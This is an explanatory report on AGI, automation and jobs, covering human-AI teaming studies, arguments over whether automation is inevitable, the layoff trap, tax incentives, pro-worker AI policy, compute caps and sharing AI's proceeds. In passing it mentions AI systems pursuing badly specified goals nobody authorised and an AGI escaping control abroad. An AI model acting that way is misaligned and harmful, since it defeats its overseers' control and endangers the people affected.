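Experiments on AI assistants usually compare people who have AI with people who don't. A firm choosing between a tool and an agent also needs to know whether a person with AI does better than the AI alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments that allowed this comparison. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

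These experiments mostly predate today's models, but the pattern will probably persist because a more accurate AI leaves reviewers fewer mistakes to correct. Suppose an AI gets 90 decisions in 100 right, and a reviewer corrects half of its ten mistakes. The review does more harm than good if the reviewer changes more than five of the 90 right answers. If the AI gets 99 right, a reviewer who spoils two right answers makes things worse even after correcting the one mistake. However, this counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who reliably catches the most dangerous ones may be worth having despite adding a few small ones.

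In the CheXpert study, the radiologists had trouble knowing when to trust the AI. According to The Atlantic, they often overrode the program when it was confident and gave up better judgements of their own when it was uncertain. The program could not describe its findings or take account of the patient's history, so they could only accept or reject its verdict. A program that could discuss the case might have helped them more.

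Later results are mixed. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people and AI appraised medical evidence more accurately together than either did alone. In a second study, non-experts came closer to expert quality when AI gave feedback on their drafts, but experts did worse when AI wrote the draft, because they stuck too closely to it. A third found that an AI teammate often reduces communication and trust within a team. The Atlantic describes a more encouraging study of 2,133 medical cases, in which doctors and AI models together were more accurate than either alone.

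Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be a much better partner than it is. Researchers normally compare AI working alone with a person working alone, so developers have little reason to make AI ask good questions or admit uncertainty. Some of the advantage of agents may therefore come from what developers have chosen to measure. If they tested teams of people and AI instead, tools might improve faster, although each task would still take some of a person's time.

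"Advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, shows how a successful partnership can end. Branwen describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were winning by choosing well among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

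Chess is unusually easy to hand over to an AI because the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. An architect's client, by contrast, may not know what they want until they see the first design. Even if the AI draws better than any architect, somebody has to decide what the building should be like, but that person could be the client, and the decisions may take only a few minutes of a project that once took weeks.

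## Can firms and countries hold back if their rivals automate?

A firm that refuses to automate will usually lose business to rivals that do, so firms can generally hold back only if rules bind all of them. A country has more freedom because it can fall behind its neighbours and still get richer every year, but it would struggle to protect its workers by acting alone. Some advocates of automation say that nobody can hold back for long. If they are right, Aguirre's fourth premise, that society can have the tools without AGI, is false.

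### Is full automation inevitable?

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, argue that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever those societies decide. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had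 irrigation, street grids, currency and tax collectors.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If Hall had given up chemistry, Héroult's process would still have given the world cheap aluminium. Similarly, one AI company probably can't prevent AGI by declining to build it. But no government was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their case is little evidence of whether a ban would work. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out any feasible inventions that nobody made, so it can't be used to estimate how many there are.

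In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) replies with examples of technologies that people knew about but did not use. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than 60 miles long. Some historians say this was because they lacked suitable animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed the carts and that the Incas had llamas. The example shows that a useful technology can go unused for centuries, but not that a society can refuse one under pressure, because none of the neighbours had carts either.

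### What earlier bans achieved

Barnett and colleagues respond to the obvious counterexamples. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity, while nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They accept that human cloning is an exception so far, but argue that it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take many decades to give any country an advantage. They conclude that bans fail against technologies that offer quick, overwhelming advantages, and they expect AI to be one of these.

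Drago objects that nobody can test this rule, since one can always say that a technology spread because its advantage was decisive, or failed to spread because the advantage was too small. The objection is fair when people judge the advantage afterwards, but they can sometimes judge it in advance. The power of nuclear weapons was obvious from 1945, which makes them a better test of the rule than cloning.

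The results of that test are mixed. Eighty years later, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Several others, including Germany and Japan, could build them but have not, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. Governments have limited the spread of a decisive technology, although some held back because an ally promised to defend them. But they did not prevent its invention, and Aguirre would consider limiting AGI to nine countries a failure, because a company in any of them could sell its AGI's labour to the rest of the world.

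Barnett and colleagues cite two other failed bans, both on things that are easy to copy. Catholic monarchies could not control the printing press, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. If building AGI takes a large and visible stock of specialised chips, AGI might resemble nuclear weapons until someone builds it. Once a model existed, someone could steal or publish it, and it would then be more like encryption software. A ban is therefore much more likely to work before the first AGI is built than afterwards.

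These cases show that a valuable technology is hard to suppress forever, but not that delay is impossible or pointless. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible. Aguirre would let humanity build AGI later, so he doesn't need a permanent ban. A 30-year delay would cover most of a working life, so for someone starting a career today it would be nearly as good as a permanent ban.

### Can people steer technology?

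Drago also argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and investors supported renewable energy long before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it now costs about as much. He wants AI that assists people to get the same support. He expects such tools to improve quickly because they have many individual customers, and he thinks the few researchers who can advance the field have real influence over its direction. He says Meta had to add a reported $500 million to a $1 billion offer to hire one of them.

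Solar power is an encouraging precedent, but competition was easier for solar panels than it would be for tools that augment workers. Electricity from a panel is as useful as electricity from coal, and panels got cheaper as factories made more of them. A tool needs a worker to use it, and that worker's pay doesn't fall as the tool's maker expands. Subsidies could keep tools competitive for some years, but after that people would have to be better than AI agents at something customers will pay for. Drago admits he can't guarantee success, and he warns that the opportunity may pass because people who lose their incomes can no longer buy the tools that would help them compete.

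Both sides have a commercial interest in their position. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies train their models. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, put the potential market at around $60 trillion a year, roughly what the world's workers earn. Their essay on inevitability ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks this undermines their claim, because nobody has to recruit for something that will happen anyway. That isn't quite fair, since they claim only that the outcome is inevitable, and new recruits could still bring it about sooner. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person.

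Predictions that AGI is inevitable may also help bring it about. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first. A government that is sure its rival will build AGI has less reason to hold back, and the rival may be reasoning the same way.

Even if full automation were inevitable, that would not be a reason to hurry. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a writer who largely agrees that technology shapes society, points out that Barnett and colleagues argue at length that full automation is inevitable but barely argue that the result will be good. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. Barnett expects people to have other sources of income by then, but anyone less sure has good reason to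 want more time.

### Why firms may automate too much

Competition can also push firms to automate more than is good for society. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think this is already happening, and one of their explanations is bargaining power, which also concerns Brynjolfsson. If workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm needs their knowledge, a manager can make them replaceable and redirect the extra pay to shareholders.

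Suppose a worker earns $50 an hour and could earn $35 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $45. The firm saves $5 an hour by switching to the machine, but the worker loses $15. The economy is $10 an hour worse off, because it spends $45 on a machine to free labour that is worth only $35 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere.

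The companies that develop AI have their own reasons to favour automation. They have built their products and sales teams around it, and start-ups that hope to sell to them, or be bought by them, tend to follow. Many AI researchers also regard AGI as the highest goal of their field. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years will see little point in spending that time on tools to help workers such as electricians.

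Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson admit that the evidence for this neglect is anecdotal. Firms may also be ignoring pro-worker tools because the tools don't work well enough or make less money. But the example of the $45 machine doesn't depend on such tools, so it is a reason to expect too much automation even where nobody could build a better tool.

Taxes may add to the pressure to automate. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, reports an estimate that the United States has taxed labour at an average of about 25 percent in recent decades, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell to about 5 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. One reason, according to Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, is a rule that lets businesses deduct much of an investment from their taxable income immediately instead of spreading the deduction over the investment's useful life.

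Suppose a firm pays these taxes on top of a worker's wage or a machine's running cost. A worker who earns $100 then costs the firm $125, while a machine that costs $110 to run costs $115.50 with tax. The firm chooses the machine, even though it uses more resources than the worker's time is worth. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that replacing the American taxes of the 2010s with the best possible ones would raise employment by about 4 percent and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points.

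The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the reasoning behind these estimates ignores the fact that a shop assistant replaced by a self-checkout machine can do other useful work. How much this matters depends on how quickly replaced workers find new jobs and what those jobs pay.

Taxes matter most when a machine and a worker cost about the same. If an AI system could do for $10 what a worker does for $100, firms would choose it under either set of taxes. The tax system may therefore explain some past "so-so" automation, but it would have little effect on the adoption of cheap AGI.

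### The customers firms lose

Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces its workers, its rivals lose some sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this can lead firms to automate even when they would all do better if none did.

Suppose two firms share a market equally. Automating saves a firm 3, but the workers it replaces then spend 4 less in that market, so each firm loses 2. The firm that automates still gains 1 overall, while its rival loses 2.

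| | Firm B keeps its workers | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its workers** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: +1 |
| **Firm A automates** | A: +1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If firm B keeps its workers, firm A gets 1 by automating and 0 by holding back. If B automates, A gets −1 by automating and −2 by holding back. A is therefore better off automating whether or not B does. The same is true for B, so both automate and get −1, when both would have gotten 0 by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

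The lost spending depends on three things:

lost spending = wage × share of pay not replaced × share of income spent in this market

The loss would be 4 if each worker earned 10, replaced a fifth of that through a new job or benefits, and spent half of any income in this market (10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4). The saving of 3 means that AI does the same work for 7 instead of 10.

A firm automates if it saves more than its own share of the lost spending. With ten firms, each would bear only 0.4 of the 4 in lost spending, so competition makes the problem worse. An agreement between some of the firms would help only partly. If half of them agreed to act in their joint interest, they would still ignore the half of the damage that fell on the others.

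### When the trap fails

A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 4, so it would not automate to save 3. The trap also disappears if displaced workers quickly find jobs that pay as well, since they then spend as much as before. If the new jobs pay better, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms automate too little.

The two firms also avoid losing out if AI is cheap enough. If AI did the work for 1, each firm would save 9 and lose 4 when both automated, leaving each 5 ahead. The workers would still lose their pay, but the owners would have no reason to regret automating. The two-firm example therefore fits mediocre AI better than cheap AGI.

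Some excess automation remains even when AI is cheap, because in the fuller model each further task is harder to automate than the last, and firms automate too many of the difficult ones. In one illustration, where AI costs 30 percent of the wage, firms in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would be best for them collectively.

A more basic objection is that somebody else may spend the money that workers lose. When AI takes over a job that paid 10, 3 goes to the firm's owners and 7 to whoever supplies the AI, including people who make chips and run power stations. If the owners and suppliers together spent half of the 10 in the same market, demand would not fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider what owners spend and find that it can't fully make up for the loss in a case like this, because the owners would have to spend 4 but gain only 3. But their calculation leaves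 out what suppliers might spend from their 7.

Prices also adjust. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to another prediction of endless layoffs and shrinking demand, argues that falling prices slow this decline because people buy more when things get cheaper. In the simplest version of the layoff model, firms produce as much as before and the price drops until everything sells. People who still have an income can then buy more with it, a gain not included in the model.

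Central banks can help as well. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend all they earn and the owners of capital save much of their income. Automation can cause a slump in this economy if policy doesn't respond, but it leads to a boom if the central bank keeps everyone employed. After a while, workers then consume more than before, despite their smaller share of income. Keeping everyone employed may be hard, because it raises inflation at first and may later require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf think the outcome may depend on policy, and they don't predict a slump.

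The best evidence for the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show. For now, the trap is a plausible danger if automation comes much faster than new jobs and governments respond badly. The argument applies to automation in general, so a ban on AGI alone would not remove the danger.

### What would a country lose by abstaining alone?

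Barnett and colleagues write that any nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. At the typical growth rates in Sytsma's model, if two countries started out equal, the one with agents would have an economy roughly 13 percent larger after five years, 29 percent larger after ten and 65 percent larger after 20. The other country's economy would still have grown by almost half over those 20 years.

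A rival's growth doesn't by itself make a country poorer, so countries are in a different position from the two firms. A country that abstained could even gain from AGI elsewhere. A medicine that an AGI discovered abroad would work just as well on the country's own patients, and many imports would get cheaper. The country would lose much less scientific progress by abstaining alone than if the whole world abstained. But it would also get little of the safety that Aguirre wants, because an AGI that escaped control abroad could harm it too.

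Protecting workers would be harder. If clients can send their books abroad, a domestic ban won't let local accountants charge more than foreign AGI services. The government could forbid that, but the country's businesses would then pay more for accounting than their foreign competitors, and its exporters would still face those competitors in other markets. Cooks and nurses would be safer, as long as the country didn't import robots to replace them.

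Companies might also move abroad. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* warns that taxes near 100 percent on AI would only move its development offshore, and a ban in one country would give developers at least as strong a reason to leave. The country would lose their taxes and some of its best engineers, and AGI might be developed just as soon.

Military power is probably the biggest obstacle to holding back. Citizens may not mind slower growth than a rival country's, but their government will notice that after 20 years the rival can buy 65 percent more weapons with the same share of national income. That figure doesn't account for the better weapons AGI might design.

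Falling behind need not be permanent, however. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smuggled designs still helped industries grow in Europe and the United States. Barnett and colleagues use this example to show that bans fail, but it also suggests that a country that waits can catch up by copying. Copying would be harder with AGI if the leading country sold only the AGI's services and kept the model secret.

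### What an agreement would have to cover

An international agreement would let countries hold back without falling behind one another. It would need to include only the countries with enough chips to build AGI and those to which AI companies could easily move. It would also have to cover armed forces, because if governments could still build AGI for military use, they would have the same reason to race as before.

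The agreement would have to cover the use of AI as well as its development, since a short program may be enough to turn a permitted model into a general agent. Members would also need a common policy on AGI services from countries outside the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a country that taxes automation could charge for it at the border, as some governments do for carbon emissions. Such a charge would be harder to apply to accounting than to steel, because a customs officer can't tell whether a person or a machine prepared a set of accounts.

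Members of an agreement to ban AGI would want proof that the others were complying. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its programme. Large data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories, but better software may let developers build AGI with fewer chips, so limits on chips would have to tighten over time. The agreement would also need conditions for lifting the ban, especially if members accepted it only as a delay.

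Some countries would give up more than others. A country with a leading AI industry would forgo large profits, and one with an ageing population would forgo labour it can't easily find elsewhere. These countries might want compensation for holding back, unless they thought AGI so dangerous that they would rather not build it even if others did. In that case they would still want an agreement to restrain the others.

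An agreement to protect wages would have to restrict more AI systems than one to prevent catastrophe. A safety agreement might ban only the most capable systems, which few companies can build. But AI of ordinary human ability is enough to replace most workers, and many more companies could build it and profit from it. Governments may therefore agree to forgo the most dangerous systems but still allow those that would replace the most workers.

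## What would steer AI toward complementing workers, and does that require forgoing AGI?

Governments could make it more profitable for firms to use AI alongside workers, and the economists who have thought most about how to do this do not propose banning AGI. Their measures could matter a good deal while AI costs about as much as the workers it might replace, but most of these measures would do little if AGI were cheap. That is the best argument for a ban, but a ban would still leave many jobs exposed because less general systems can do much of the same work.

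### Nine policy directions

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine ways for public policy to favour AI that makes human expertise more valuable.

| Direction | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|
| Health care and education | Government pays for much of both, so it can ask for AI that supports their staff |
| AI expertise in government | A federal advisory division helps agencies set goals for AI and buy it well |
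| Research grants | Public money pays for research on AI that works well with people |
| Prizes | Developers compete for public money, so officials don't have to pick the winner in advance |
| Taxes | Hiring or training a person carries the same tax as buying a machine |
| Competition policy | Limits on takeovers and predatory pricing leave room for start-ups with other business models |
| Worker voice | Unions and others help shape how firms use AI, and safety rules limit untested systems and intrusive surveillance |
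| Ownership of expertise | Workers and creators get more control over AI training that uses their skills |
| Occupational licensing | Looser rules let nurses, paralegals and others use AI to do work now reserved for more senior professions |

The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is enough to make a difference. By early 2026, spending on AI data centres and hardware in the United States was running at more than a hundred times that rate. But studying how doctors use a diagnostic program takes far less computing than training a leading model, so a small budget could go further on that kind of research.

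The directions also don't all help the same workers. Looser licensing lets nurse practitioners compete with doctors, and Gans notes that doctors would be unlikely to call that pro-worker.

### Equal taxes on people and machines

In the earlier example, a firm chose a $110 machine over a $100 worker only because it would have paid much more tax on the worker. If the firm paid a 15 percent tax on both, the worker would cost $115 and the machine $126.50, so the firm would keep the worker.

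A government can close the gap between taxes on wages and software by raising the tax on software or cutting the tax on wages. A higher software tax would fall on tools that help workers, such as an electrician's diagnostic assistant, as well as on programs that replace them. Cutting the tax on wages avoids this problem, but the government then has to raise the money elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues want equal treatment for training too, so that teaching staff to use a new system is taxed no more heavily than buying one that needs fewer staff.

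Acemoglu has since also proposed a tax on digital advertising, in a July 2026 essay that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He blames the industry's interest in automation partly on large companies that live by selling software and advertisements, and he hopes the tax would weaken their hold on the market. The tax would help workers such as electricians only indirectly, and it could do so only if the companies that gained market share were more interested in these workers than the companies that lost it.

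### Paying for care and teaching

Acemoglu and colleagues think health care and education suit pro-worker AI because doctors, nurses and teachers make decisions about individual people, and because productivity in both sectors has grown slowly. Health care takes about 18 percent of American GDP and education about 6 percent. Government insurance programmes pay for 43 percent of health spending, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools.

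In 2009, about 10 percent of US hospitals had electronic health records. Congress then introduced payments for hospitals that adopted them and penalties for those that didn't, and within a decade nearly all had them. This is good evidence that a large buyer like the government can get a technology adopted, but weaker evidence that it can make the technology good for staff. Many doctors complain about the hours they now spend typing.

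One proposal is to use the payment rules of Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public health insurance programmes, to support care by nurse practitioners and other non-physicians who work with AI. Suppose the programmes paid $80 for a visit to a nurse practitioner with an AI assistant, and nothing for a consultation with AI alone. Clinics would then have a reason to employ the nurse practitioner even if AI alone could handle the visit for $5.

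Unlike equal taxes, this instrument would therefore keep working however cheap and capable AI became. But if the AI alone were just as good, taxpayers would be paying $75 a visit to preserve a job. A government short of money could also use the same power to pay only for the AI.

### Who owns what workers know

Firms increasingly train AI on recordings of their employees at work. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that few people would willingly train an apprentice meant to replace them. They want the law to give workers more ownership of their skills and creative output, though they don't claim that all AI training is theft.

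This proposal answers one of Gans's complaints, that most of the nine directions don't address a market failure. He argues that economists should first identify something the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels. He has a point about building expertise in government, which is sensible whatever one thinks of automation. But if a company can copy a worker's knowledge without paying for it, the market is failing to price an important input, and firms will automate more than they would if they had to pay. The tax gap is also a distortion, and it has a specific remedy.

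However, owning the rights to their expertise might not earn each worker much. Suppose 1,000 aircraft mechanics have similar skills and a developer needs recordings of 50 of them. If each mechanic can sell separately, the developer will buy from the 50 who ask for the least, and the other 950 will compete with the same machine without having been paid. Mechanics would do better if a union negotiated for all 1,000, so the value of these rights probably depends on the stronger worker voice that Acemoglu and colleagues also recommend.

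### AI designed for collaboration

Economic incentives can favour collaborative AI only if somebody knows how to build it. Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-writes the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, propose a research agenda for building it in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026). They argue that AI research has concentrated too much on replacing people, partly for commercial reasons and partly because of the culture of computer science.

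One of their aims is to build "white-box agents", which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work. Most AI systems learn from finished products. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, but not on the sketches and revisions behind them, may produce another picture in the same style but can't show a painter the steps. Programming is an exception because public code repositories record how programs developed. Law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable, so researchers would first have to collect records of how people do the work.

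Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which AI agents learned to produce finished programs with no readable code. They think such agents would replace programmers, whereas agents that write code can amplify programmers' abilities.

The example is a good one, but it also shows the idea's limits. Actual coding agents do write readable code, and programming is one of the occupations where people delegate most. Readable work is quicker to check, and checking is often what makes agents expensive, so white-box agents could speed up the move from tools to agents. Whether programmers gained would still depend on how much more software people wanted. Unger and Narayanan also acknowledge that the records needed to build these agents are the same ones companies are now collecting for automation.

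Another aim is speed, because a faster model might keep people more involved even if it was no more capable. Someone who gets only three answers an hour will naturally stop conversing with the model, delegate larger pieces of work to it, and do something else while waiting.

Kulveit and colleagues want developers to test human-AI teams rather than AI alone. Suppose model A scores 70 alone and 72 with a person, while model B scores 60 alone and 80 with a person. Developers will try to make more models like A if they use an ordinary benchmark, which ranks it first, whereas a benchmark for teams would favor B. The team benchmark would also need to count the person's time, since a firm may prefer a score of 78 that takes one minute of attention to a score of 80 that takes an hour.

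A team benchmark could correct a bias in research, but it wouldn't guarantee anyone a job. If a later model scored 90 alone and 85 with a person, the benchmark would give firms a reason to remove the person.

Steering AI toward complementing workers does not require a ban. Unger and Narayanan favour a bottom-up, market-driven approach, and they report that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to collaboration between workers and AI after automation disappointed them.

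### Can anyone know which direction is better?

Critics doubt that governments can pick the right kind of AI. A post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, draws on Gans to argue that technology's effects on jobs are unpredictable and come from millions of business decisions that no federal plan can control (AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026)). Tadepalli, who thinks the effects depend on the economy rather than the AI, adds that AI companies readily adopt the language of augmentation. In May 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company wanted to build tools to elevate people rather than entities to replace them, so if a government subsidized augmenting AI, every developer would presumably apply.

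These objections are strongest against measures that require an official to classify products, and much weaker against equal taxes, which leave the choice to firms.

In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and Gans answered them. The first exchange, collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), was about safety. Acemoglu suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" (systems that pursue badly specified goals in ways nobody authorised) rather than superintelligence. Gans replied that a system could easily be both. According to Gans, Acemoglu's remedy is to restrict AI to safe domains, much as laboratories contain dangerous pathogens.

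Gans objects that such walls would prevent experimentation, or leave it to a privileged few. He thinks that if governments had taken this approach from the start, most people would not have AI in their lives. He would rather deal with the harms as they appear, and he is optimistic because societies have learned to manage people, who also have distortions. The comparison is a bit too comforting, because a company can run the same flawed model in thousands of firms at once, while a dishonest accountant can harm the clients of only one.

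Acemoglu's second question was about democracy. He argued that if AI is going to transform work, science and politics, democratic institutions should decide its direction rather than leave it to experts. This partly avoids the problem of prediction, because voters often have to choose without knowing exactly where each direction leads. Gans also accepts that people at AI companies build their own preferences into the models, and that the public has had no say in them. He is less willing than Acemoglu to restrict AI before anyone has seen what it does.

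Gans has also made a more formal case for learning from experience. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his study for the journal, it is hard to find out whether AI will replace workers without putting it on the market, so slowing it down makes little sense. But the argument is weaker if society can't reverse the decision to release it.

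A firm that regrets replacing its support staff can cancel the software and hire people again. A profession that has trained no juniors for ten years would take longer to recover, and nobody can recall an AGI model once it has been stolen or published. By Gans's test, the case for caution is therefore stronger for AGI than for an office assistant. Learning about AI's effects can also be slow. Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, economists still disagreed about how much of the fall in young people's employment was due to AI.

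### Do these economists want a ban?

Acemoglu and colleagues do not call for a ban on AGI or on automation, and they argue that society should pursue both automation and collaboration. Of their nine directions, the closest to a prohibition is a limit on untested AI that could put workers at risk. The walls that Acemoglu favours would be more restrictive, but he defends them as protection against dangerous behaviour, not against job losses. *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026) targets "excessive automation".

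They do dislike the pursuit of AGI. Brown reports that Acemoglu called it "the enemy of pro-worker AI" because it draws attention away from tools that help people. According to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), he also wanted public discussion to move away from AGI, and wrote in his July essay that the most important tool for steering AI "is not a silver bullet policy" but a change of perspective. Aguirre also wants companies to stop pursuing AGI, but he would compel them to.

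Steering policy would also target how firms use AI, while a ban on AGI would prohibit a kind of system regardless of its use. In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, Simon Johnson describes pro-worker AI as "deploying AI in a way that increases the demand for human expertise." By that definition, the same model can be pro-worker at one firm and not at another.

The larger difference is about what AI will soon be able to do. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AGI was distant, though they could not rule it out, and that governments should prepare for several possible futures. In his July essay, Acemoglu still expected AI to be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. If he is right, a ban on AGI would forbid something nobody can build, and better incentives would do far more for workers. But AI agents have improved quickly since 2025, and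 his forecast looks too low to base plans on.

If AGI did arrive and was cheap, most of the incentives would fail. Suppose it could do for $10 the work of someone who is paid $100 and costs the firm $125 including tax. To make the two equally expensive, the government would have to tax the AI at 1,150 percent. A tax that high would effectively be a ban, and firms would have a strong incentive to evade it. Steering without an actual ban would therefore protect most human work only if AI remained expensive or unable to do much of that work. Otherwise, the options would be a ban or some way for people to live well without the work.

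### Would a compute cap protect jobs?

Aguirre wants legal caps on the computing used to train and run AI, backed by security features in the chips. Such caps are easier to enforce than a rule about what AI does to employment, because officials can count chips and operations. But the amount of computing that goes into a model is a poor guide to how many jobs it threatens.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the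 very largest models to have used more.

A cap of 10^26 operations would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models. Those models are not AGI, but firms already use systems like them to write code, answer customers' questions and check documents, often while hiring fewer people. A lower cap might have blocked some of these systems, but it would also have blocked assistants that doctors and scientists use. It would still have allowed narrow systems that replace drivers or clerks, because those need much less computing.

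The right cap would also keep falling. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^24 in four years. A fixed cap would therefore soon stop protecting anyone.

Some AI researchers are considering limits based on a different measure, "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model can compress text after its first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. This would capture improvements in method that a compute cap misses. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Much of what makes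 a model useful at work comes from that stage, so a limit on loss would also be an unreliable way to protect jobs.

Caps on running AI affect wages more directly, because they can raise the wage ceiling. If a cap on total computing raised the cost of an hour of AI accounting from $8 to $40, a human accountant could charge up to $40. But Aguirre wants the cap on operation to keep AI from being too powerful or too fast, which suggests a limit on each system. A firm could obey that limit and still run a thousand copies. A cap on the total would protect wages better, but it would raise the cost of computing for biologists predicting protein shapes as much as for firms replacing their accountants.

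### Protecting jobs below the cap

Even Aguirre expects AI tools to displace many workers, so a country that banned AGI would still need policies to help them. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted, adaptable measures because AI will affect some occupations much more than others. A ban on AGI is poorly suited to addressing those differences because it applies equally to call centres and building sites.

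The most direct way to protect a job is to require a person to do it. If the law requires a pharmacist to approve every prescription, pharmacists keep that task whether the alternative is a narrow program or AGI. Such a rule protects jobs in a way that a compute cap can't, and it doesn't forbid any kind of AI. But patients pay for it, and it doesn't protect them if a pharmacist approves a thousand prescriptions a day without reading them.

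Governments already reserve some work for people in this way, and could extend the practice to courts, schools and hospitals. Extending it to most of the economy would be hard, because someone would have to decide, occupation by occupation, which tasks machines may take over, and every trade would have a reason to ask for protection. If AGI were available, the cost of each exemption would also grow as the machines improved. A general ban on AGI would avoid these decisions, but it would protect only the work that less capable AI can't do.

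## Why not build AGI and share the proceeds?

The main alternative to forgoing AGI is to let it take over the work and pay people from what it produces. If AGI raises output as much as its supporters expect, there would be plenty to share. But people might not be able to keep the payments coming once nobody needed their labour. Sharing the proceeds would also do nothing to prevent a catastrophe caused by AGI. Delaying AGI might prevent one, but some people now alive would die before the benefits arrived.

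### What a share of output would pay

Leaders of AI companies have proposed redistribution themselves. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman expects the price of labour to fall towards zero and wants governments to tax capital and use the money to give citizens ownership and wealth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suspects that a large basic income will be only a small part of the solution.

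A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. A public wealth fund owns shares in companies and pays the returns to citizens. Under universal capital ownership, people hold the shares themselves. Opponents of AGI like some of these ideas too. *Keep the Future Human* suggests a fund that would use taxes on AI companies to buy their stock, even if nobody builds AGI.

Suppose American output is $30 trillion a year, or about $88,000 for each of 340 million people. A fifth of that would give every adult and child about $17,600. If AGI tripled output, a fifth would give each person about $53,000. That is what each person would get today if Americans divided all their pay equally, assuming pay is 60 percent of output. If output rose by only 70 percent, replacing all pay would take 35 percent of output. Nobody knows which increase is more realistic, and *A New Theory of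 Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes forecasts of output after AGI as "radically assumption-sensitive".

The payment would also have to grow with the economy. A fixed $17,600 would shrink from a fifth of output to about 7 percent once output tripled. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) therefore suggests linking a basic income to total output or total capital.

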